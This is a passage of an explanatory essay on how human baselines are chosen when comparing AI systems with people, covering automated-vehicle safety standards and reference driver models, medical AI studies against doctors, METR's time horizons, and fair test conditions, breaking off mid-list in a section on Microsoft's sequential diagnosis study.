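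The draft sets the standard at equal to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. Britain's Law Commissions had earlier put forward three candidates:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a previous government proposed a "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some of them wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

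According to *Automated vehicles*, nobody has a measurable definition of "higher than careful and competent", and many of the behaviours that respondents suggested for this standard also appeared in their descriptions of "careful and competent". The government also worries that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives. The lack of a definition is a weaker reason than it looks, because a standard could require half as many injuries without describing how a better driver behaves.

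The government considered and rejected numerical targets of that kind. British fleets will be too small at first to give statistically reliable crash rates, safety varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. These are good reasons to leave a target out of the initial authorisation, but they will be weaker in the yearly review of the whole fleet that the Act also requires, once the vehicles have covered enough miles.

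The draft lists what a careful and competent driver does, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. According to the draft, vehicles that behave this way should collectively be as safe as such drivers, but this is an assumption. A driving examiner who passes a learner after a short test can rely on the learner's ordinary human understanding of what a ball rolling into the road might mean. An automated system could drive well in every test and still fail in a situation that no human would find difficult. The consultation acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks.

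The draft is more precise about data. When a company compares its vehicle with human drivers or uses data from them, those drivers should be representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules", in comparable places and circumstances. This excludes drunk drivers, who would make the vehicle look safer by comparison. The draft doesn't say how skilled the drivers should be, so a sober, law-abiding novice would qualify.

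The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a much higher standard for systems that keep a car in its lane. Under that standard, a "careful and competent driver" would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The same phrase could therefore describe most sober motorists in one country and a small, highly skilled group in another.

Members of the public seem to care about this difference. Participants in six workshops for the British government often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous, and they accepted it more readily when it was clear that it meant better than the average driver. One suggestion, which other participants liked, was to use the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

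### Whoever was easy to recruit

Vehicle regulators have at least named a kind of driver, whereas AI researchers often use whoever is available as the reference human. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to use graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers and report the result as a human average.

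In the broadest check on this practice, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025, *Position*) reviewed 115 human baselines used in tests of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. They used a checklist of recommendations they had drawn from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

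Romero and colleagues summarise the shortcomings found in such reviews, including small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no report of uncertainty. The checklist therefore covers how researchers design a baseline, carry it out and report it. Readers need all three to know what "human-level" means in a particular paper, because testing the wrong people undermines the comparison at least as much as running the test badly.

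A small sample can make a comparison inconclusive even if the people in it are well chosen. Suppose ten engineers average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of all such engineers runs from roughly 59% to 81%. An AI that scores 78% has beaten the average of these ten, but it could still be worse than the average engineer. With a hundred engineers and the same spread, the interval shrinks to about 67% to 73%, and the AI's lead becomes convincing.

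A larger sample doesn't help if the people in it lack the relevant expertise. Testing a thousand crowd workers could give a very precise estimate of how well untrained people read mammograms, but a hospital couldn't use that baseline to judge whether an AI reads them as well as a radiologist does.

### A cross-section of adults or a common scale

Burnell and colleagues want a baseline that isn't tied to any profession, because they aim to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning. The AI would do the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Researchers would then report the percentage of people the AI outperformed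 on each faculty.

The education requirement is a compromise. The researchers want to include the full range of human ability, but they also want to predict performance in real situations, which often require knowledge people learn at school. The requirement means that "human" in their results leaves out a large part of humanity.

Percentiles on separate faculties are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is right for each faculty alone but may not be right for all ten together, because the people the system beats at memory may not be the people it beats at reasoning. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system just above the median on each would beat only about one person in a thousand on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the true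 share would be larger, but it could still be well below half.

Romero and colleagues object to the way a human average depends on the particular questions and the particular people. A system might be "above human level" on one benchmark and below it on another merely because one set of questions was harder or one group of volunteers was better educated. They would place questions, people and AI systems on common scales, one for each ability, anchored to the population of the whole world. If a share $p$ of the world's people could answer a question, its difficulty level is

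$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI's level then means the same thing on old and new benchmarks, including those no human has taken.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the method has to estimate $p$. The researchers took published results from school assessments and cognitive tests. They gave a language model each question, the share of test-takers who answered it correctly, and a description of the group, then asked it to predict the share for a different population. To check the predictions, they had the model extrapolate from subgroups to the full group of test-takers, for which they knew the real share. The best versions of the method had low errors. After calibration, current AI ranked higher relative to people on knowledge than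 on other abilities.

The check covers the easier part of the problem, which is predicting how all the pupils in an international assessment did from the results of some of them. Predicting how a 60-year-old farmer who left school at 12 would do is much harder. For a claim about human performance, results from a few hundred real adults are better evidence than a language model's estimate of how eight billion people would do. The common scale is more attractive for following progress over several years, because researchers keep replacing benchmarks as AI systems master them, and without a common scale each new benchmark needs a new human sample.

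Neither approach provides a human to compare with when an AI system fails at a job. A hospital gains little from knowing that a program has better attention than 95% of high-school graduates. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that anyone deploying a system in a particular setting must also test it on the work it will do there.

### Which doctors

In medicine the choice is usually between kinds of doctor, and it can change the result even when the AI stays the same. An early and influential example is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), in which McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues at Google and several hospitals tested a program on past mammograms from Britain and the United States. The program is long out of date, but the study is still useful because it included several human baselines.

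Most of the comparison used decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary practice. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The program reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 compared with those readings. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, with a further opinion if they disagree. The program's advantage over the first British reader alone was much smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points. The researchers reported that the program was non-inferior to the second reader and to the readers' joint final decision, meaning it was worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

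So the program was clearly better than a single American reader, somewhat better than a British first reader, and about as good as the British system as a whole. Expertise may explain part of the gap between the countries. Britain expects its screening readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while the American legal minimum is 960 over two years. But the patients and the time between screenings also differed, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the readers.

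In a separate reader study, McKinney and colleagues had six American radiologists interpret 500 of the American cases, and the program outperformed all six. The radiologists were qualified to read mammograms in the United States, but they weren't a panel of the country's leading breast specialists, and six people are too few to represent American radiologists in general. The result supports the claim that the program did better than these six qualified radiologists, but not the much broader claim in many headlines that it was "better than doctors".

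A later review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025), combined 83 studies of generative AI on diagnostic tasks and separated doctors by expertise. The AI's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of doctors as a whole, and was almost the same as that of non-expert doctors. Expert doctors were significantly more accurate than the AI, by about 16 percentage points.

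The review shows that grouping all "physicians" together can hide large differences between them. The same AI could have matched doctors in a study that recruited mostly trainees and fallen well short of them in one that recruited consultants. The review covers only studies that had appeared by June 2024, so it doesn't show how today's models compare with specialists.

Sometimes a generalist is the right baseline. If a clinic has no dermatologist and the nearest one has a six-month waiting list, a program that examines moles there will replace a general practitioner's judgement. The clinic therefore needs a comparison with the general practitioner to decide whether to use the program, although a comparison with a dermatologist would show how much patients are missing by not seeing one. It is misleading, however, to test generalists on cases they would normally refer to someone else and then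 announce that the AI has beaten doctors. Readers could easily draw that conclusion from Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which tested generalists without their usual tools on some of the hardest published cases in medicine.

### Whose hours

Software researchers often measure a task by how long a human takes to do it, so the measurement depends on which human they choose. The best-known example is the time horizon of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

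They gathered about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a few seconds' work to many hours' work. Skilled people with backgrounds in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them, and researchers estimated times for the rest. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the human time $t$:

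$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%. An AI with a time horizon of two hours therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take these people two hours. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI can work, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

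Romero and colleagues consider this comparison more meaningful than a benchmark score because it puts AI and people on one scale. They add that the human sample is very specific and, like any sample, biased. Two features of the timings show how much the sample can affect the comparison.

METR averaged the times of successful attempts only, which left out about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks. This can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose three engineers try a task. One finishes in an hour, another finishes in two hours, and the third gives up after six. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successes, which is 1.4 hours. If the third engineer would have finished after 12 hours, the geometric mean for all three would have been 2.9 hours, about twice as long.

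Counting only successful attempts tends to make time horizons too short, since an AI that solves the task gets credit for 1.4 hours of human work instead of 2.9. It also unintentionally changes the reference human as tasks get harder. Nearly everyone succeeds on an easy task, so the time describes a typical recruit, while on a hard task it describes the ablest or most persistent recruits. No remedy is perfect, because a failed attempt has no completion time, and someone who gives up may have been bored rather than unable to do the task.

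METR's recruits were also usually new to the code they worked on. To see how much this mattered, the researchers timed hired contractors on a small number of real issues from METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the projects' maintainers. Both groups could program well, but the maintainers already knew how the code was organized and why.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours, measured in contractors' time. If the same ratio applies, the tasks on which it succeeds half the time would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A company that would otherwise hire a contractor should use the two-hour figure, but one that wants to know whether the agent can take over from its own maintainers should use the 7 to 24 minutes.

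The contractor is arguably the fairer comparison for judging the agent's skill, since both start without knowledge of the project. But that comparison is less useful to a customer whose database the agent has just deleted, if the maintainer who would otherwise have done the job knew the table was still in use.

The ratio matters less for trends. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. If contractors take ten times as long as maintainers on every task, using maintainers' times instead of contractors' divides every horizon by ten and leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the ratio may be larger for long tasks than for short ones, because big changes require more knowledge of a project. In that case, horizons measured in maintainers' time would have grown more slowly. A handful of issues is too few to show whether the ratio changes with task length.

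## Simulating a reference driver and checking the simulation

METR could pay engineers to attempt the same tasks as its AI agents, but nobody can rerun a crash with a human at the wheel, so companies and regulators usually use a reference driver model. Its equations calculate braking and, in some models, steering from the positions and speeds of vehicles. Researchers can check such a model by testing it on conflicts that real people have already faced, and two models in a United Nations regulation did badly on this test.

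### Putting a simulated driver into a recorded conflict

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested those two models on near-crashes from American roads. The recordings came from a study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars that carried cameras and other sensors. In each near-crash, a slower car in the next lane cut in abruptly and the volunteer had to brake. The researchers replayed each event in four steps:

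1. Reconstruct the event. They marked the other car's outline in the video by hand, calculated its position from the markings, and corrected the distance with radar readings where they had them.
2. Remove the real response. They found the moment at which the volunteer's car first decelerated at 0.2 m/s², which is very gentle, and held its speed constant from then on.
3. Insert the model. The car continued at that speed until the model called for the brakes, and the model controlled it after that.
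4. Compare the results. They recorded whether the cars collided, when each driver braked, and how far the other car had moved across by then.

If a simulation ends in a collision, analysts can also estimate how badly people would be hurt. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, feed the details of the impact into a statistical model that gives each person's chance of a serious injury. They count a collision between vehicles as a serious-injury event if that chance is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. So even if a simulated human and an AI both hit someone, the human can do better by hitting them more slowly.

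The method has two weaknesses that no choice of model can fix. First, the other car repeats its recorded path whatever happens behind it, although a real driver who heard a horn might have swerved back. Second, the model starts with the real driver's speed and following distance.

### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157's two driver models, which help regulators judge which motorway collisions a human could have prevented, can brake but not steer.

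One of them uses fixed delays. A car in the next lane can wander up to 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane before the simulated driver starts to react. Once the car strays further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brakes. The driver then brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 metres ahead and travelling 8 m/s slower is 2.5 seconds away, and the driver would not brake yet. When the driver does brake, the deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², a hard stop.

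The delay of 1.15 seconds is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide. If it moves sideways at 1 m/s, it is about 0.7 metres into the driver's lane when the model starts to brake. At 2 m/s, the whole car is already in the lane by then.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, is named after fuzzy logic, which allows a situation to be partly dangerous. It projects the paths of both cars and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The defensive score measures how far the driver has departed from a defensive margin, and the collision score measures how close a collision is. While the collision score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the defensive score, reaching a comfortable limit of 4 m/s² at a score of 1. Once the collision score rises above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

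A mistake in either model would affect which automated cars look acceptable. If the simulated human brakes too late, some crashes that a careful person would have avoided will count as unpreventable, and the automated car will not be blamed for them. If the simulated human brakes too early, the car may be required to avoid crashes that no real person could avoid.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues used 38 of 685 recorded events. An earlier project had taken the first 209 with usable data and cut them to 51, removing events in which the driver was distracted, the driver steered instead of braking, or the conflict didn't look dangerous. Olleja and colleagues then dropped another 13, mostly because the video was too poor to reconstruct the event.

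| | Real drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median braking time compared with the real driver | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked in 34 of the 38 events, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver. It crashed in three events that the real drivers had escaped. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, as the worked example would suggest. Three crashes out of 38 understates the problem, because when the researchers simulated a driver who did nothing, the cars collided in only 24 of the events. The model's crash rate is better measured as three out of those 24, since avoiding a collision in the other 14 required no reaction.

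Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were probably no safer than average drivers. About two-thirds of the drivers in these events were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. A model that brakes later than these volunteers is hard to defend as competent and careful.

The results for the fuzzy model are more ambiguous. A careful driver should brake earlier than an average one, so a median lead of 0.7 seconds could be appropriate. But in five events the model braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues suspect that it misclassifies ordinary drifting within a lane as the start of a lane change. If so, it would avoid some crashes by accident. If a car drifts slightly, settles, and then swerves across two seconds later, the model may already have slowed because of the drift,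 whereas a careful human would have ignored the drift and reacted too late to the swerve.

### What near-crashes leave out

All 38 real drivers avoided crashing, so a model could only match their crash record or do worse. A model with superhuman reflexes would have matched it, and so would one that braked whenever a car appeared in the next lane. Olleja and colleagues recommend adding crashes that attentive people failed to avoid, which are needed to detect superhuman reflexes. Needless braking has to be tested in ordinary traffic, and an earlier test they cite, on everyday motorway driving, found that the fuzzy model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line.

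Near-crash data also leave out the most careful drivers. The original study found most of its events by searching for hard braking or swerving, so it would have missed a driver who saw the other car edging over and eased off the accelerator. It would also have missed a driver who noticed nothing and was lucky. Olleja and colleagues think the careful drivers outnumber the lucky ones, which is another reason to doubt that the recorded drivers were unusually good.

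Luck can also distort the crash count. People's reactions vary from moment to moment, and a collection of near-crashes includes only drivers who reacted in time. Suppose attentive drivers crash in one in ten conflicts. A perfect simulation of those drivers might still crash in about two of 24 conflicts that the real drivers escaped, because its reactions would also vary and would sometimes come too late. So a few crashes don't necessarily show that a model is worse than people.

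Luck probably doesn't explain the fixed-delay model's poor results, though. Only three of the 685 events in the original search were crashes, which suggests that drivers rarely failed in conflicts like these, even allowing for the final 38 being more dangerous than most. The model was also slow in most of the events where it didn't crash.

### NIEON and the speed of surprise

Olleja and colleagues say the fixed-delay model is slow partly because it doesn't account for urgency. People react faster when a situation develops faster. Waymo had already built this into NIEON, a model it introduced in 2022 and whose name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. NIEON is probably the model behind Waymo's 14 mph figure for Santa Monica, since the company's statement linked to a post from 2022.

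NIEON starts the clock when something violates the driver's expectations, for example when a car that should be giving way keeps coming. Its response time $T$ is a linear function of the ramp-up time $r$, which is how long the surprising event takes to build up:

$$T = a + b\,r$$

Waymo fitted the line to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. With invented values of 0.4 seconds for the intercept $a$ and 0.6 for the slope $b$, a driver responds in 0.7 seconds if the car ahead brakes hard and the surprise takes half a second to build up. If a car creeps out of a side road and the surprise builds up over two seconds, the driver responds in 1.6 seconds.

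The intercept sets how strict the standard is, because lowering it makes the simulated human respond faster in every conflict. This is roughly like choosing a quicker percentile of the population. Waymo uses a larger intercept for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars are held to an easier standard around other vehicles. Kusano and colleagues justify the difference by the greater risk of severe injury to people outside a car. They say that Waymo will tighten both standards over time, but they don't give the value of either intercept.

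Small changes in the intercept can greatly change the impact speed. In the Santa Monica illustration, a driver who reacted in 0.8 seconds hit the girl at 14 mph. If she had appeared at the same distance, a driver who reacted in 0.6 seconds would have hit her at about 9.5 mph, and one who reacted in 1.0 seconds at the full 17 mph.

Someone also has to decide when the surprise begins. A driver passing a school might be surprised when a child's head appears above a bonnet, or only when the child steps into the lane. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to some scenarios requires expert judgement.

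### Thirteen thousand scenarios

Waymo uses NIEON to decide whether new software is ready for the road. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, the company ran its software and NIEON through more than 13,000 simulated conflicts, about half of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Engineers had staged many of the conflicts on a test track, using mannequins where a person would have been in danger, and generated others entirely by computer.

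The engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events, and it did. Grouping prevents good results with vehicles from masking bad results with pedestrians, but the software can still do worse than NIEON in individual scenarios.

Kusano and colleagues concentrated on conflicts of medium difficulty, because scenarios where NIEON always or never avoids a crash can't distinguish a quick driver from a slow one. This is efficient, but it leaves out situations that any human would find easy and a machine might not. Waymo relies on other tests to find those. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results don't give a crash rate.

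In some scenarios, pedestrians stepped out from behind parked vehicles or, in one case, jumped from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. These tests compare Waymo's car with NIEON when a hidden pedestrian suddenly appears. They don't establish that NIEON reacts as a person would there, because that would require data from people.

### Where NIEON is hard to beat, and where it is easy

Once a conflict has begun, NIEON has two advantages over any real driver. First, it never looks away from the road, as all real drivers sometimes do. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* calls it a driver that "simply does not exist in the human population". Second, the simulation runs each conflict three times, once with braking alone, once with a swerve to the left and once with a swerve to the right. NIEON is credited with the best outcome of the three, while a real driver has to choose one response without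 knowing how it will end.

Beating NIEON in such a conflict is therefore an achievement. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, and avoided 12 collisions to NIEON's 10.

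NIEON is much less impressive before the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict from avoiding a collision once the conflict exists, and their comparison covers only the latter. According to Waymo, its simulated car prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions in the earlier study without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down to let another car turn. If anticipation helps the machine that much, it presumably helps careful humans a good deal too, but NIEON gets none of that benefit.

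One of Waymo's results shows how a car's approach can affect the standard it is judged against. In a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the previous software braked lightly and passed close by. The new version braked earlier and harder, which was more cautious but led to more simulated collisions. Compared with NIEON, however, it was only one collision worse, because the car's new behaviour also changed when NIEON began evasive action. Waymo reasonably accepted the new version, but the same effect could make a car that approached badly look better than it should.

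### ReD, a driver who changes plans

NIEON mainly describes when a person reacts, which is not enough when the right response is unclear. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) found that drivers who meet an oncoming car in their lane tend to wait before acting, so general assumptions about reaction time fit them poorly. Waiting can be sensible because the other driver may return to the correct lane, and an early swerve could then cause a crash.

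In June 2026 Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model that also simulates what the driver decides to do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo and the other three at Delft University of Technology, where Waymo funded part of the work.

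ReD repeats the following steps every 0.2 seconds. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how quickly it appears to grow, so it misses small changes far away. The model then generates 75 possible paths for that vehicle over the next six seconds. At first it favours paths that obey the rules, such as staying in lane, but if the other driver breaks a rule, the model no longer favours paths that obey that rule.

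The simulated driver then checks the current plan against those paths. Let $\epsilon_t$ be how much worse the plan looks at step $t$ than the best outcome the driver could want. The model treats this as surprise and adds it up:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

While the total $E$ is below 1, the driver keeps the plan and extends it by one step. When $E$ reaches 1, the driver looks for a new plan. $E$ reaches 1 in two seconds if each step adds 0.1, and in 0.4 seconds if each step adds 0.5. Urgent situations therefore produce fast reactions without a separate rule for urgency. The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly surprise accumulates.

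The new plan can combine braking, accelerating and steering. The model samples a limited number of candidate plans, because people can't consider every option in a second, and chooses the one with the best overall score. Collisions and leaving the road count heavily against a plan, while keeping to the lane, keeping to the desired speed and learning more about an uncertain situation count in its favour. If the plan stops working, surprise builds up again and the driver makes another.

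In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly while both cars were travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to form a new plan. Moving a foot between the pedals took 0.2 seconds more, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of conflict, each with one other vehicle.

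| Conflict | Human data | Used to tune the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Pooled results from earlier experiments and road recordings | Yes |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three variants, in a British driving simulator | Yes |
| A car turns right on a red light into the driver's lane | 26 people for each of two variants, in a Canadian driving simulator | No |

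The model has 26 main parameters. The researchers took 12 from earlier work, set one by simple logic, and adjusted the remaining 13 by hand until the model behaved like the people in the first two conflicts. Of the hand-set values, $\lambda$ and the penalty for a collision matter most. A moderate change in $\lambda$ can make the simulated reaction times much less realistic.

The model was tuned by hand, so its good fit to the first two conflicts is less surprising, and even that fit was imperfect. When the oncoming car crossed only slightly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than people's, because one set of parameters simulates a single driver and the experiments had many drivers.

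The red-light conflict was a fairer test because the researchers kept the same 13 values instead of retuning the model. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the participants, it avoided most collisions when the turning car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed when that car went through without stopping. This is considerably better evidence for the model than either of the Regulation 157 models had.

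But some of the model did change between conflicts. Schumann and colleagues programmed in only the traffic rules that mattered for each one, so the simulated driver at the red light expected the turning car to give way. Without that expectation, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision, unlike the people. Any driver with a green light would expect the same, so adding the expectation was reasonable, but it had to be programmed in. Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and free of hand-coded rules, which may be true of the version it uses internally. Schumann and colleagues say that a general set of rules is feasible but that they didn't build one.

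The results also leave it unclear what kind of human driver ReD represents. Waymo calls it a careful and competent driver, but the participants in the simulators weren't chosen for their care or competence. About a tenth of the Canadians in the harder variant crashed without any noticeable reaction. ReD is designed to reproduce some human failures. When an oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most participants crashed, apparently because they couldn't tell which way the car would go, and the model crashed 82% of the time. Having the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 52%.

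That realism helps predict what people would do. But it could also make ReD an easier standard for an automated car to beat than NIEON, which would have tried both sides of the oncoming car and kept the better result. Whether ReD is too lenient depends on how a careful, competent driver would have done, and the experiments don't separate such drivers from the rest.

### Whether ReD anticipates danger

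Waymo's most important claim for ReD is that it "can model proactive avoidance", that is, how a competent driver avoids entering a conflict. This would answer Koopman's objection that comparisons like the one in Santa Monica start too late.

The model does have some of the necessary parts. It favors actions that leave enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes hard, and actions that reduce uncertainty. An earlier model it builds on dealt with driving past objects that block the view. Schumann and colleagues report that, in a supplementary simulation with limited visibility, the value placed on new information substantially affected how the model drove.

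All three comparisons with people began when another vehicle did something unexpected, and none involved a pedestrian or anyone hidden from view. Removing the value ReD assigns to information made almost no difference to the results, because the driver had little opportunity to learn more before acting. The human data therefore tested this part of ReD less than any other part, even though it would matter most beside a queue of tall cars.

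Schumann and colleagues are more cautious than the announcement, saying that the model needs further work to deal with several road users hidden behind obstacles. Its account of vision was also designed for vehicles straight ahead, and would need additions to represent how people notice a pedestrian stepping in from the side. Waymo may have made these improvements since, but the published evidence supports ReD as a model of how people respond to one visible vehicle. It doesn't yet show that ReD slows down for a hidden child when a careful person would.

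Outside researchers could test this, because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, including benchmarking in published studies. The researchers could ask volunteers to drive past a simulated school with a line of stationary cars, on many runs where no child appears and a few where one does, and then run ReD on the same street. The runs without a child would be the most informative, because they would show how much people slow down when they have seen only the school and the stationary cars.

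## Setting fair conditions for the people tested

Volunteers in a driving simulator know that researchers are watching and that nobody can get hurt, and either fact might change how they drive. Every test of people alongside an AI differs from the real job in some way. Some differences make the people look worse than they are at work, and others make them look better.

### What hinders people and what helps them

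A doctor at work can look up a drug, phone a colleague or ask for the old notes. An engineer has a familiar editor and can search the company's code. A test without these resources measures what people can do from memory, which is rarely how they treat patients or write code. Time limits and pay also affect how people perform. Someone paid a small flat fee per case earns more per hour by answering quickly, and may give up on a case they would have stayed late at the hospital to work on if the patient had been real.

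People also do worse in a format they aren't used to. In an early trial of AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, 20 primary care doctors held typed consultations with actors playing patients. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 66% of the time, and AMIE's was right 78% of the time, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*. The doctors rarely consult by typing, and they couldn't see how ill the patient looked. Discussing a newer study, AMIE's developers say that text-only conversations don't reflect a real clinic, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

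A scoring rule can distort the comparison even more. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues' *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that works through simulated emergency cases in an electronic health record. In the first submitted version, the agent matched 94.6% of the medications patients were already taking, and the doctors matched 5.1%. One referee pointed out that the agent had instructions to list every drug, while the doctors could write "Continue home meds", normal shorthand that scored zero. Another said the task suited an AI agent, not a human. The researchers later compared the agent with more doctors. Pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* describes its diagnostic accuracy in the published study as similar to theirs overall.

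Other conditions make people perform better in a test than they would at work. They may concentrate harder because someone is watching, and they can focus on one task without a ringing phone or a full waiting room. Someone has often gathered and organized the information for them. For example, a written case might mention a patient's trip to Peru, which a real patient might not bring up unless asked. Similarly, a clear specification saves an engineer from having to work out what a program should do.

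Fatigue is harder to classify. As Cowley and colleagues note, researchers can give an algorithm many trials without worrying that it will tire. A long test can put people at a disadvantage, but people also get tired at work. If a hospital wants an AI for the night shift, radiologists who slept well and read scans for only an hour are an unrealistically good baseline.

### Performance and competence

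The AI should be tested under fair conditions too. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies apparently expect things to fall, since when watching a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. When they drop their toys, it is apparently because they can't control their hands, not because they don't know that things fall.

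Firestone describes three ways to stop such limits from distorting a comparison of people and machines:

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the programs look through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
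2. Give people the machine's limits. A program may label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until we learn that it has to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
3. Give each a suitable version of the task. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but fail abruptly if the patch gets any smaller. Programs seemed to lack this sharp threshold until researchers let them use patches chosen for programs instead of people.

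Some differences between people and machines remain under fair conditions. Nine image-recognition networks of the time performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone takes this as evidence of a real difference in ability.

A clumsy prompt, a strict answer format or missing tools can hinder a language model. Ying and colleagues cite research showing that such extra demands can hide what a model can do. Critics can also apply an unfair standard. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that people tend to score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. On the other hand, an AI benefits if someone has already described the patient in writing, if it saw the answers during training, or if its developers tuned it on similar problems.

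Firestone wants to know whether machines and people process information in similar ways, but someone deciding whether to use a machine usually cares more about how well it performs. One program labelled an overturned school bus on a snowy road a "snowplow". Perhaps it would have done better with freer labels, but a car that uses the program with the same fixed list could make the same mistake. A limit in a deployment test is unfair only if it would not apply in actual use.

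### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis study

Microsoft's comparison of its system MAI-DxO with doctors shows how much these conditions can matter. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, took 304 consecutive case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive. Earlier studies had usually shown the whole case at once. Nori and colleagues made the doctor or AI work for the information, as follows:

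1. The case opens with two or three sentences, such as a 52-year-old man with fever and respiratory failure.
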